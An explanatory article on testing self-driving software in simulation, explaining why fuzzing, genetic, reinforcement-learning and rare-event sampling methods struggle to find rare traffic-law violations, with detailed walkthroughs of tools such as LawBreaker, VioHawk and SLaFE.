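# Why generative and reinforcement-learning scenario generators struggle to find rare safety violations

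## How driving software is searched for violations in simulation

Developers of self-driving cars test the driving software in simulated traffic, because tests on real roads are expensive and seldom produce the situations that matter most. Scenario generators are programs that create the simulated traffic and look for situations in which the car crashes or breaks a traffic law. Some randomly alter existing situations and keep the promising results. Others train a model to produce dangerous situations, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

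The software under test is the driving system. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, describes two designs. A modular system passes data along a chain of parts for sensing, perception, planning and control, while an end-to-end system goes straight from sensor data to driving commands. Many experiments in this field use Baidu's Apollo, an open-source modular system. It recognises obstacles and traffic lights, predicts where the obstacles will move, plans a path, and turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

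A simulator supplies the roads, physics, weather and other traffic around the driving software. Each test runs a scenario, which specifies the map, the weather, the traffic lights, and how all other road users start and move. For the ego vehicle (the car that the driving system controls), the scenario sets only a start and a destination, and the driving system decides how to get there. The tester therefore can't script a violation by the ego vehicle, and can only arrange surroundings that might lead to one.

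In *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021) treat a scenario as a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of everything on the road. Their scenarios usually last 30 to 50 seconds, or 300 to 500 scenes at ten per second. They tested five situations, including a left turn at a junction without lights, each with between 11 and 47 adjustable parameters.

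### One turn of the search

The search method comes from fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software in which a program keeps altering existing inputs until one makes the software fail. In tests of driving software, the input is a scenario. A seed is a scenario that the search starts from or keeps for further change, and a mutation is a change to a seed, such as adding a car, having a pedestrian step out sooner, or making the rain heavier.

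A tester might want to make the ego vehicle cross a double yellow line, which New York's traffic law forbids. The seed might be a two-lane road with such a line and one slow car ahead of the ego vehicle. The search program picks this seed from its store, lowers the slow car's speed by two metres per second and sends the new scenario to the simulator. The simulator runs the scenario with the driving system controlling the ego vehicle, and records a trace of every road user's position and speed at every moment. An oracle, which is a pass-or-fail test written in advance, then checks whether the body of the ego vehicle ever touched the double line. If it did, the program saves the scenario as a violation. If it did not, a scoring function uses the trace to compute how close the run came to a violation, and the program uses that score to decide whether to mutate the scenario further.

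Tools differ a good deal in this last step. *VioHawk* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) returns every tested scenario to the store and picks the next seed at random, with higher-scoring scenarios more likely to be chosen, so that the search does not get stuck on one that scored well early. Other tools keep only the best scenarios found so far.

A program can predict the result of a simulation without running it, but only roughly, because driving systems contain learned models whose behaviour is hard to foresee and small differences in a scenario can change the outcome. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the ego vehicle follows another car into a right turn while a pedestrian, hidden by that car, crosses the road. When the leading car drove at 3 metres per second, the ego vehicle detected the pedestrian late and hit them. At 4 metres per second it detected the pedestrian earlier and braked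 in time. At 2 metres per second it again detected the pedestrian late, but was moving slowly enough to stop.

### What a run costs

Such a search spends nearly all its time simulating driving. Zhong and colleagues measured an average of about 40 seconds per simulation, against about 10 seconds to generate a whole batch of new scenarios. Li and colleagues capped each scenario at 30 seconds, but a search that ran for the full three hours without finding the target violation completed only about 120 to 270 runs, depending on the tool. Runs therefore averaged roughly 40 to 90 seconds, including overheads.

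Fuzzing conventional programs is several orders of magnitude faster than testing driving software in simulation. The *status screen* page in the documentation of the fuzzer AFL++ recommends a speed of over 500 executions a second. A sample display in the user guide for its predecessor, AFL, shows 891.7 executions a second and 27.4 million in total. At 40 seconds each, that many driving runs would take one simulator about 35 years.

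A driving search with two hundred tries can't spend them on mutations that almost never help, as a fuzzer with millions of tries can. Running more simulators in parallel would help, but the capacity to do so seems less common than one might think. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, reports that practitioners found the tool by Zhong and colleagues promising but lacked infrastructure for large-scale, arbitrary simulation. Many of their scenarios came from driving logs, which they could not freely modify.

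### Why traffic laws are harder targets than collisions

A collision means the same thing on every road, and the distance from the ego vehicle to the nearest obstacle gives a usable score at every moment of a run. Collisions are easy to produce. As Zhong and colleagues point out, a stationary object in the car's path is enough to cause one, although finding a varied set of collisions takes much more work.

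A traffic law typically applies only when a car is making a particular manoeuvre on a particular kind of road, while the lights or other road users are in a particular state. A scenario has to create these conditions before the driving system can break the law. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, add that laws and their interpretation vary by region, and that existing tools often need a separate oracle for each rule. Testing for violations therefore requires many different searches rather than a single search for crashes.

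A fault in Apollo 7.0 shows why violations can be hard to find in simulation. Li and colleagues found that the software will overtake across a double yellow line, because the code that decides whether a lane change is allowed checks for a single solid line but not a double yellow one. The defect is present on every drive, but it has no effect until the planner has a reason to change lanes, so the ego vehicle stays in its lane on an empty road. To expose the fault, a scripted vehicle (one whose movements the tester controls) has to be positioned so that the planner chooses to overtake. Since the overtaking may well end without a crash, a tool that checks only for collisions would record the run as a success.

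### Turning a law into a number

A program that searches for violations of the law needs each law in a form that it can check against a trace. One common choice is signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) credits it to Maler and Nickovic (2004). Its simplest formulas compare a measured quantity with a threshold, for example "speed below 80 km/h". Connectives such as "and" and "not" combine these comparisons, and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" specify when they must hold. Each operator can have a time limit, as in "eventually, within the next three seconds".

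Checked this way, a rule is either kept or broken. Robustness adds a degree. For a single comparison, robustness is the margin by which the comparison holds, and it turns negative when the comparison fails. The other cases follow from what the words mean:

- "Always" takes the smallest margin in the whole trace, since one bad moment breaks the rule.
- "Eventually" takes the largest, since one good moment is enough.
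- "And" takes the smaller of its two parts.
- "Not" flips the sign.

Suppose the speed limit is 80 km/h and the ego vehicle reaches a top speed of 60 km/h. The rule is "always, speed below 80", and its robustness is the smallest value of 80 minus the speed, which is 80 − 60 = +20. This means the vehicle stayed below the limit by at least 20 km/h.

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, turn this around and score the violation. Their formula would be "eventually, speed above 80", its robustness is the largest value of the speed minus 80, and the same run scores 60 − 80 = −20. A run with a top speed of 85 scores +5. Anything at or above zero counts as a violation, so the search tries to push the number up. (Li and colleagues describe another way of scoring the 60 km/h run, as 60/80 = 0.75 of the way to breaking the limit.)

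Because the score for "and" is the lower of the two parts' scores, improving the other part leaves it unchanged. Suppose a violation requires a speed above 80 km/h and, at the same moment, a gap of less than 10 metres to the car ahead. At 60 km/h with a gap of 12 metres, the two parts score −20 and −2, so the overall score is −20. A mutation that closes the gap to 5 metres meets the second condition, but if the speed is unchanged, the overall score is still −20.

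### How LawBreaker steers by the score

LawBreaker is the clearest example of a search guided by robustness. Sun and colleagues first designed a language for writing traffic laws from the driver's point of view, with variables such as the colour of the light ahead or whether a stop line lies within a given distance. A law written this way can be reused on any map, whereas an earlier tool required the tester to know the identity of each traffic light and to write a new specification for each scenario.

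Sun and colleagues' worked example is Article 38 of China's road traffic regulations, which lets vehicles continue through a yellow light if they have already crossed the stop line. LawBreaker expresses this as two conditions that must always hold. If the light is yellow and the ego vehicle is at or past the stop line, its speed must rise above 0.5 km/h within two time steps. If the light is yellow and the line is still a short distance ahead, its speed must fall below 0.5 km/h within three time steps. These numbers are not in the law. Sun and colleagues chose them because an oracle needs exact thresholds, and users can set others.

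A vehicle can now break the clause in two different ways, by hesitating on the line or by rushing through. LawBreaker lists such violations mechanically. It turns a rule of the form "always, if *a* or *b*, then *c*" into two targets, "at some moment *a* holds and *c* fails" and "at some moment *b* holds and *c* fails". It produced 82 targets from all the Chinese laws that the simulator could test.

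The search itself is a genetic algorithm, a method that breeds new candidates from the best of the old ones:

1. The program generates a first population of random scenarios and runs each of them.
2. It computes the robustness of every trace for every target still open. A target that reaches zero or more comes off the list, and the program saves the scenario. For each remaining target it stores the scenario with the highest score so far.
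3. To choose a parent, it draws one stored scenario from the better half and one from the whole store, and takes whichever scores higher. It repeats this until it has enough parents.
4. It mixes values between pairs of parents, though never the positions of vehicles or pedestrians, because that could create impossible scenes. Then it mutates the results. Continuous values such as speed, position and weather receive a random shift drawn from a bell curve, cut off at the limits of what is valid.
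5. The new population goes back to the simulator.

Sun and colleagues used populations of 20 over 20 generations, for a total of 420 runs. At 40 seconds each, these would take a little under five hours. Because Apollo's perception module was still under development, they gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects, as its makers recommended. Misread obstacles therefore can't explain the results. Apollo violated 14 of the Chinese laws, and 173 of the generated scenarios also ended in accidents.

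Sun and colleagues compared their score-guided search with 420 purely random scenarios, in three situations and on two versions of Apollo, with four repetitions each. Their search hit between 16.25 and 25 of the 82 targets on average, and random generation hit between 14.75 and 23.75. The guided search did better in every pairing, but by less than five targets each time, and in one case by less than one. Some of the missed targets may be unreachable in those three situations, but the gain from scoring is still fairly small. One possible reason is that the mutation in the fourth step above is random. The score is used to select the parents, but not to choose which vehicle to move or in which direction.

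Li and colleagues claim that LawBreaker and its successor, ABLE, get close to rare violations but then stall because they lack "deterministic guidance", a rule for what to change and how. ABLE trains a generative flow network, a model that builds scenarios step by step and favours those with a high reward. Li and colleagues say that MORLOT, a reinforcement-learning tool, also lacks this guidance. Liu and colleagues say much the same of several other fuzzers, but they blame the failures of LawBreaker and ABLE on formal languages that miss part of the laws' meaning. Both groups are also promoting their own tools, VioHawk and SLaFE, which supply the missing guidance.

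## What makes a violation rare, and how many runs it takes to meet one

A violation can be rare in at least three senses. It may depend on a situation that cars seldom meet on real roads. It may occur in only a tiny share of the scenarios a generator can produce. Or the driving system may seldom commit it, even in the right situation. A violation that is rare in one sense can be common in the other two.

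*A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rare event in which a child runs into the lane after a ball. Recorded driving contains few such events, so a generator that replays recordings will seldom produce one. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) cites a Waymo study of 6.4 million miles of driving, in which 11 unusual kinds of scenario, such as birds flocking across the road, made up 0.03% of the data.

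How rarely a generator produces a violation depends partly on the tester's settings. A scenario can have hundreds or even thousands of attributes (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*), and the tester decides which may vary and how far. If a pedestrian may step out at any moment of a 30-second run, few scenarios put the pedestrian in the road just as the ego vehicle arrives. Many more do if the tester limits that moment to the two seconds around the vehicle's arrival.

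The third kind of rarity depends on the driving system being tested. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a car cutting in front of a truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. In plain random tests, a simple textbook driver model collided in 40.1% of runs, while a commercial truck planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs.

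Apollo's overtaking across a double yellow line is probably rare only in generated scenarios. Slow cars are common on two-lane roads, and the ego vehicle may well cross the line whenever its planner selects an overtaking maneuver. But a generator that places vehicles at random will seldom put a slow one in the right place. The situation with the child and the ball, by contrast, is rare on the road but easy for a tester to script.

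The chance that one run of a search shows the violation is the share of generated scenarios that create the right situation, multiplied by the chance that the driving system then errs. If one scenario in 100 creates the situation and the system errs one time in ten, the chance per run is 1 in 1,000. How rare the situation is on real roads affects this chance only if the generator imitates real traffic. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a mode of testing in which this rarity plays no part, because the test takes the hazardous situation as given and simulates only the system's reaction over a few seconds.

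Better scenarios raise the chance of creating the situation. Once a scenario does create it, simply repeating that scenario can expose a system that errs one time in ten, as long as the runs differ. They often do, because of random sensor errors or software timing.

### Narrow conditions multiply

A violation's rarity depends on how many of the scenario's attributes it constrains, and how tightly. Suppose a violation requires a scripted vehicle's position, speed and timing each to fall within a particular tenth of its permitted range. If the generator picks the three values independently, one scenario in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 qualifies. A fourth condition of the same width makes it one in 10,000. Attributes that have no effect on the violation leave this share unchanged, so a violation is not necessarily hard to find in a scenario with a thousand attributes.

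*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) measures such a share for a simple cruise-control problem, in which a car has to brake behind another. The test used starting states that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 m/s², but allowed it only 3 m/s². About 0.8% of these states led to a collision, all in a small region near the edge of the set. The same problem occurs in reliability engineering. In *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) describe a power supply that fails by the shortest route only if the backup breaks down twice in quick succession while the mains lasts almost as long as it can. A simulation has to draw all of these times in the same run to produce this failure, so most runs miss it.

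### The run count

If runs are independent and each has a chance *p* of showing the violation, the chance of at least one violation in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It takes about 3/*p* runs to reach a 95% chance. The table shows these chances for a search that completes 200 runs in three hours, roughly the pace of the traffic-law experiments by Li and colleagues.

| Chance per run | Chance of at least one violation in 200 runs | Runs for a 95% chance | Time needed |
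|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 300 | 4.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 3,000 | 45 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 30,000 | about 19 days |

The same arithmetic limits what a test with no violations can show. The 2,000 runs without a collision in the truck test took 26 hours. They show only that the collision rate under those conditions is probably below 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

The chance of seeing a fault also depends on how the runs are divided among types of scenario. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) distinguishes faults that can appear in many types of scenario, such as a general error of perception, from faults confined to a single type. Suppose a tester divides 200 runs equally among ten types, and a fault appears in 1 run in 100 of one type and never in the others. Only 20 runs can reveal the fault, so the chance of seeing it is 18%, compared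 with 87% if all 200 runs were of that type.

All these figures assume independent draws. A search that works should need fewer runs, because it uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Tang and colleagues report that their tool found its first critical scenario after 32.1 scenarios on average, against 71.5 for the best of three rivals, one of which was random testing. But the failures they counted, collisions with other vehicles or failures to reach the destination, were fairly common. Independent draws need 1/*p* runs on average, so an average of 71.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 70 per run. A search can also do worse than independent draws if it spends its runs on variations of a seed that never leads to a violation.

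### Graded and flat landscapes

A search's score largely determines whether it needs fewer runs than the table gives. On a graded landscape, the score rises as scenarios get closer to a violation, so a near miss scores higher than a harmless run and the search can follow the increase. On a flat landscape, the score changes only at the violation itself, so a run that missed by a metre scores the same as a drive along an empty road.

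A score that reflects partial progress can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Take the violation with three conditions, each met by one value in ten, and suppose the score counts how many hold. A search that varies one attribute at a time and keeps each success needs ten runs per condition on average, or 30 in all. If the score changes only when all three hold, random draws need 1,000 runs on average. The figure of 30 is an ideal case because conditions interact in real traffic, and a change that helps meet one may undo another.

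Most scores give the search only partial guidance. For a rule with an "and", robustness improves only when the worse part improves. A condition such as "the light is yellow" is either true or false, so there is no natural measure of how close a run came to meeting it. A graded score may also steer the search toward runs the tester did not intend to find. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) scored runs by time to collision, measured from the centre of the ego vehicle. Cars that hit its side got closer to the centre than cars that hit its front or rear, so the runs scored as most dangerous included many sideswipes.

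### Finding one violation or measuring how often it happens

A developer needs only one example of a fault to repair it, but needs the failure rate to judge whether the car is safe enough, and estimating that rate takes far more runs. Plain random (Monte Carlo) sampling needs roughly 1/(*p*ε²) runs to estimate a probability *p* with a relative error of ε. If a violation has a probability of 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 runs will probably turn up one case, but estimating its rate to within 1% takes ten million. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the same figure. Ten million runs would take 17 years at 200 runs per three hours.

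Brute force can work with a much simpler simulator. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports about 800 million random runs over three weeks at four variants of an intersection. They produced some 5,000 failures, or about one per 160,000 runs. Full driving software in a detailed simulator is far too slow for that many runs. Researchers have therefore borrowed two methods from statistics, importance sampling and splitting, which estimate a small probability from fewer runs and find violations along the way.

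### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenarios more frequent and then corrects the count. If the altered sampler produces a certain crash 50 times as often as ordinary traffic would, each occurrence counts as one fiftieth of a crash. Finding a good sampler is hard because nobody knows beforehand which scenarios end in a violation.

O'Kelly and colleagues tried this on a simulated stretch of the I-80 highway in California, with the ego vehicle and five other cars. They first trained models of ordinary human driving on recorded traffic. Each scenario then consisted of the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, plus 404 numbers that shaped the other drivers' behaviour. Their procedure, the cross-entropy method, runs as follows:

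1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current sampler, which at first imitates ordinary traffic, and simulate them.
2. Rank the runs by their shortest time to collision and keep the most dangerous, for instance the worst 1%.
3. Shift the sampler towards the scenarios kept, with more weight on those that ordinary traffic would also produce.
4. Repeat with new batches. Then draw a final sample from the best sampler and count each dangerous run by its corrected weight.

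The trained sampler boxed in the ego vehicle and made the cars behind it drive 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, a final sample of 100,000 runs estimated that probability with a standard error of 9 in a million, against 14 in a million for plain sampling. This comparison leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to train the sampler. With a slower, camera-based driving system, O'Kelly and colleagues cut the training to 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, which is still a hundred times as many runs as a 200-run search.

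One of the two methods in a recent truck study by Warner and colleagues follows the same cycle but uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into new samples resembling its training data. The method began with 500 random sequences of perception errors, kept the 30% that brought the truck closest to another vehicle, trained the model on those, and repeated this with 500 more. In 300 further runs, the model caused nine collisions. Four were physically unavoidable by the time the truck could have braked, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Their second method, based on reinforcement learning, caused collisions in 94.6% of its runs, but through far less likely errors and with less variety. Neither method's collision rate is a failure rate for ordinary driving, since both methods chose the errors in order to cause collisions.

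A sampler can also learn to find failures and still give a useless estimate of their probability. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, trained a sampler with the cross-entropy method to break the rule against impeding traffic. It broke the rule more and more often, but its estimate of the probability fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, when the true value was about 0.0036. The sampler had settled on a few extremely unlikely failures and missed the more likely ones.

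### Splitting

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing the path to it into more likely steps. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is the product of four chances of 1 in 10, so estimating it takes far fewer runs if one can define three intermediate stages on the way to the violation and estimate each step separately. With 1,000 runs per step, about 4,000 in all, the relative error would be around 19% in the ideal case. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs for the same accuracy. As events get rarer, the number of runs needed grows with 1/*p* for plain sampling but with the logarithm of 1/*p* for splitting, as *SCARCE* (2026) sets out for a common variant.

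The adaptive version sets the stages during the search. Innes and Ramamoorthy applied it to a four-second highway lane change, with robustness as the score. They fixed the starting positions and the other cars' movements and varied only the ego vehicle's perception errors, so they were studying rarity that came from the driving system alone.

1. They ran 250 simulations, each with its own random perception errors, and computed the robustness of every run.
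2. They discarded the 25 safest runs. The scores of the discarded runs set the threshold for this stage.
3. To replace each discarded run, they copied a surviving one up to the moment when its score first crossed the threshold, and simulated the rest afresh with new random errors.
4. They repeated this until the threshold reached the point of violation. Multiplying the shares of runs that survived each stage gives the estimated probability.

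One study tested four rules based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and used 100,000 plain runs to establish the true violation rates. Samples of 250 plain runs gave a fair estimate for the most common violation, which occurred in about 9 of every 1,000 runs, but found no cases of the other three. Splitting came within about a third of the true rate for the three more common violations. For the rarest, which occurred in about 5 of every 100,000 runs, its average estimate was seven times too high, and the spread between repetitions was larger still.

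Plain sampling missed some violations partly by chance. At the true rates of two of them, a sample of 250 runs would contain at least one case 39% and 59% of the time. Plain sampling also used fewer runs than the staged method. When each stage discards a tenth of the runs, reaching a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 65 stages, which adds about 1,600 partial simulations to the first 250.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting to whole scenarios, including the weather and the behaviour of other cars. They tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on a simulated highway. They made small random changes to the surviving scenarios, much as a fuzzer mutates its best seeds, instead of restarting runs midway. They estimated that near or actual collisions occurred in about 1 in 10,000 simulations. For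 their rarest events, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold compared with the same number of plain runs. Plain sampling did better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000.

Both experiments used random changes, with no rule for choosing which car to move or which error to enlarge. A search can therefore reach a rare violation without deterministic guidance, given a graded score and thousands of runs. It may still be difficult when scenarios have many attributes. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* already used similar techniques and named scenario spaces with many dimensions as a key limitation.

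Splitting needs the graded score because its intermediate stages are thresholds on that score. Dengler and colleagues call the choice of score, which measures distance to the target, the main factor in the method's efficiency. If every run has the same score, the method has no way to select the safest runs to discard or the better ones to copy. Innes and Ramamoorthy call this "extinction", and for their rarest violation it happened unacceptably often when they discarded too few or too many runs at each stage. The cross-entropy method has the same weakness, since it can't pick out the most dangerous 1% of a batch if all the runs score the same. In Innes and Ramamoorthy's experiment, its scores on that violation improved for about six rounds and then stopped improving, and it never found a case.

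## What deterministic guidance is, and how it differs from a score

A score measures how close a run came to a violation. Deterministic guidance is a rule that selects which part of the scenario to change, and in which direction, to move the scenario closer to that violation. A search can have a score without guidance, as LawBreaker does.

In the speed-limit example from Li and colleagues, a top speed of 60 km/h under a limit of 80 scores 0.75. A top speed of 40 would score 0.50, so the search ranks the faster run higher. But the score is the same whether a slow car, a sharp bend or a red light kept the vehicle at 60, and each cause requires a different mutation. LawBreaker's score of −20 for the same run doesn't help in choosing a mutation either.

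LawBreaker made that choice at random, which can be slow. Suppose a scenario has 40 adjustable numbers, and the only helpful change is to increase one particular number. A search that picks a number at random and randomly raises or lowers it needs 80 tries on average to make that change. At 40 seconds per run, a single step takes nearly an hour.

Li and colleagues blame indicators such as top speed, which reduce a whole run to one number and discard most of what happened in it. VioHawk instead maps where the car may not go, where it could go, and where the two areas overlap. It uses these areas both to score a run and to decide where to put other vehicles. In its developers' tests, VioHawk reproduced 40 of 42 known violations, while no rival reproduced more than 13. But VioHawk differs from LawBreaker in both its score and its mutations, so this result alone can't show whether the score or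 the mutations made the difference.

### From a law to an area on the map

VioHawk handles laws about manoeuvres such as braking, turning, overtaking and parking, but not laws about things such as turn signals. Li and colleagues count 43 suitable laws among 50 that earlier researchers had considered. A car breaks one of these laws by being somewhere it is not allowed to be at that moment. Li and colleagues call that place the hazardous area, and they build it from two parts.

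The driving intention is the manoeuvre the law governs and the kind of road where it takes place. VioHawk has five: crossing an intersection, crossing a crosswalk, changing lanes, following a lane, and parking. For a law about intersections, it collects every intersection within 50 metres of the ego vehicle's starting point, since the vehicle is unlikely to reach any others in a short run. For a law about parking, it uses the whole road.

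The driving condition consists of a restricted area and the states that make this area hazardous. All the states must hold at once, and otherwise the hazardous area is empty. Four of the laws in Li and colleagues' tests break down like this:

| Law | Driving intention | Restricted area | States that make it hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| On yellow, only vehicles already past the stop line may cross | Cross an intersection | In front of the stop line | The light is yellow and the ego vehicle is behind the line |
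| Do not pass a crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it | Cross a crosswalk | The crosswalk | A pedestrian is on the crosswalk |
| Do not affect vehicles in the next lane when overtaking | Change lanes | In front of the other vehicle | The two vehicles are in adjacent lanes |
| Do not park within 20 feet of a crosswalk | Park | Within 20 feet of the crosswalk | The ego vehicle's speed is zero |

The hazardous area is the overlap between the roads chosen for the intention and the restricted area. VioHawk recomputes it during the run because lights change and vehicles move. If several vehicles are nearby, the overtaking law produces a separate hazardous area in front of each. The same areas serve as the oracle, which reports a violation if any part of the ego vehicle ever touches one.

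A tester still has to choose the intention, area and states for each law by hand from a prepared list. This is less work than writing a new oracle, but the tester has to interpret the law correctly.

### Where the car could go

A hazardous area matters only if the ego vehicle can get there. VioHawk therefore uses reachability analysis to compute the drivable area, the part of the road that the vehicle could physically reach in the near future without a collision. Reachability analysis works out everything a system could do from its present state, without predicting what it will do.

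*Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) gives a compact version for a single lane. It starts from the car's position and speed and assumes only that the acceleration stays between −*a*ₘₐₓ and +*a*ₘₐₓ. The set of possible positions and speeds, *R*, then grows from one time step to the next:

*R*(*t*ᵢ₊₁) = *A* *R*(*t*ᵢ) ⊕ *B* [−*a*ₘₐₓ, *a*ₘₐₓ]

The matrix *A* moves each possible state forward at constant speed, *B* adds the effect of an acceleration, and ⊕ combines every state with every permitted acceleration. The method then enlarges each of the other vehicles by the length of the ego vehicle plus a minimum distance, and removes the road that the enlarged vehicles occupy. The reachable road that remains is the drivable area.

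Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². After two seconds it will have moved between 10 and 30 metres. If another vehicle, once enlarged, occupies the lane from 22 metres onwards, the drivable stretch at that moment runs from 10 to 22 metres.

On a road with several lanes, the car also has choices to make, such as passing one vehicle on the left and then another on the right. VioHawk uses an algorithm from Söntges and Althoff's *Computing Possible Driving Corridors for Automated Vehicles* (2017), which computes the union of all possible motions for a sequence of such choices. Their related paper, *Computing the Drivable Area of Autonomous Road Vehicles in Dynamic Road Scenes* (2018), treats the car as a single point with limited speed and acceleration. Such simplified models deliberately overestimate the area so that they include every path the car could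 take, but they may also include places that a real car, with its limited steering, could not reach. A high VioHawk score can therefore be partly due to road that the ego vehicle could never use.

### How VioHawk chooses a change

Once a run is over, VioHawk divides it into frames of four seconds. For each frame it calculates

score = hazardous drivable area ÷ total drivable area

and the highest value becomes the scenario's score. VioHawk also remembers which frame produced it, since this most critical frame determines where the next mutation will aim. A scenario's chance of becoming the next seed is proportional to its score.

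So far this is only a score and a way of using it. The guidance comes from the next step. VioHawk divides the surroundings of the ego vehicle in the most critical frame into eight zones and ignores the three behind it, where there is no drivable area. Of the other five, it selects the zone with the most safe road, meaning drivable area that is not hazardous. It then tries to fill that zone with traffic, using five operators:

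- It can add a vehicle at the centre of the zone. The new vehicle follows its lane, avoids obstacles and obeys the traffic lights.
- It can slow a vehicle down.
- It can speed a vehicle up.
- It can move a vehicle's starting position backward.
- It can move a vehicle's starting position forward.

The zone limits which of these changes VioHawk may make. If a vehicle is already inside the zone, VioHawk only slows it or moves it back, but it may also speed up neighbouring vehicles or move them forward.

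In an invented example, the ego vehicle drives in the left of two lanes, with a double yellow line on its left. In the most critical frame, it has 200 m² of drivable area, of which 180 m² is safe and 20 m² is hazardous because it lies on the line. For simplicity, the ego vehicle arrives at this frame in the same position every time.

| | Safe, ahead | Safe, ahead to the right | Safe, to the right | Hazardous | Total | Score |
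|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 90 m² | 60 m² | 30 m² | 20 m² | 200 m² | 0.10 |
| A slow car blocks 70 m² ahead | 20 m² | 60 m² | 30 m² | 20 m² | 130 m² | 0.15 |
| Another car blocks 50 m² ahead to the right | 20 m² | 10 m² | 30 m² | 20 m² | 80 m² | 0.25 |

VioHawk first puts a slow car in the zone straight ahead, which has the most safe road. Once that car fills most of the zone, the zone ahead to the right has the most safe road left, so VioHawk puts the next vehicle there. A random mutation could just as easily have put a vehicle on the other side of the double line, where it could have covered part of the hazardous area and lowered the score.

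The hazardous area stays at 20 m² throughout. The score rises from 0.10 to 0.25 only because the ego vehicle has fewer legal places to go, and it is no closer to the line than before. The score is also not a probability, since a driving system that stays behind the slow car would keep to its lane even at a score of 0.25 or higher.

### How deterministic the guidance is

For a given recorded run, VioHawk's rule always selects the same frame and the same zone, and the zone determines which types of change are permitted. The size of each change is random, and so is the choice of seed. A speed change is between 1 and 5 m/s. A shift in starting position is between 0.5 and 2 metres half the time, between 2 and 5 metres a quarter of the time, and between 5 and 10 metres otherwise. Li and colleagues describe these as "deterministic mutation operations" on the page for the published software, but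 only the aim of each mutation is deterministic.

The ego vehicle's response is also uncertain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't force the driving system into the hazardous area. They expect that a vehicle with little safe road left will probably have no other choice, but it can often brake and wait. On the road with the double yellow line, a planner without Apollo's fault would follow the slow car for as long as necessary. Guidance therefore raises the chance of creating the situation, but a violation still depends on a fault in the driving system.

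VioHawk could also have the surrounding vehicles block the ego vehicle so completely that it has no legal way out. A violation would then reveal no fault in the ego vehicle, much like the four unavoidable collisions in the truck study by Warner and colleagues. VioHawk's oracle counts every entry into a hazardous area, avoidable or not. However, Li and colleagues traced the previously unknown violations they found to causes in Apollo's code, which suggests that at least those were real faults.

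Another weakness is that VioHawk can add or move vehicles only at the start of a scenario. To fill a zone 16 seconds into the run, it has to place a car in advance, and the car's position may have changed by then. Li and colleagues rely on the runs being short and on the other vehicles following their lanes steadily, so that a car placed ahead and to the right of the ego vehicle will probably still be there later.

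Li and colleagues checked how often this fails. Of 426 changes made at the start frame, 75 (17.6%) lowered the scenario's score. Some of the other 351 may have left it unchanged, so the number that helped is unknown. They give no matching figure for random changes, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance the rule is. They consider the failures tolerable because a lower-scoring scenario is less likely to become the next seed. VioHawk's guidance therefore depends on its score to limit the damage when a change aimed at the right zone goes wrong.

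The calculations take little time compared with simulated driving. VioHawk takes 1.63 seconds on average to estimate the drivable area for one frame, and these estimates take up about 17% of the total search time. Without them, a search could complete about 20% more runs in the same three hours. The guidance therefore saves time overall if it reduces the number of runs needed by more than about one in six. The actual threshold is lower, because the score uses the same areas, so the guidance doesn't account for all of the estimation time.

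### What SLaFE adds

Liu and colleagues built SLaFE on the same idea and kept the same score, the share of the drivable area in which the car would break the law. They call that part of the area the trigger region. They mainly changed how the tool derives this region from a law, mutates scenarios, and reuses them.

In SLaFE, a large language model interprets the law. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, in two stages. The first prompt asks it to describe the moment of the violation, with the road users involved, their states, and what the ego vehicle does wrong. A series of further prompts then extracts five items from that description:

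- the ego vehicle's intended manoeuvre
- the place of the violation
- the required states of the road users
- the ego vehicle's position relative to some reference point
- the map elements that must be present

For a law about pedestrians on a crosswalk, the trigger region is the crosswalk, and it becomes active when someone is walking on it.

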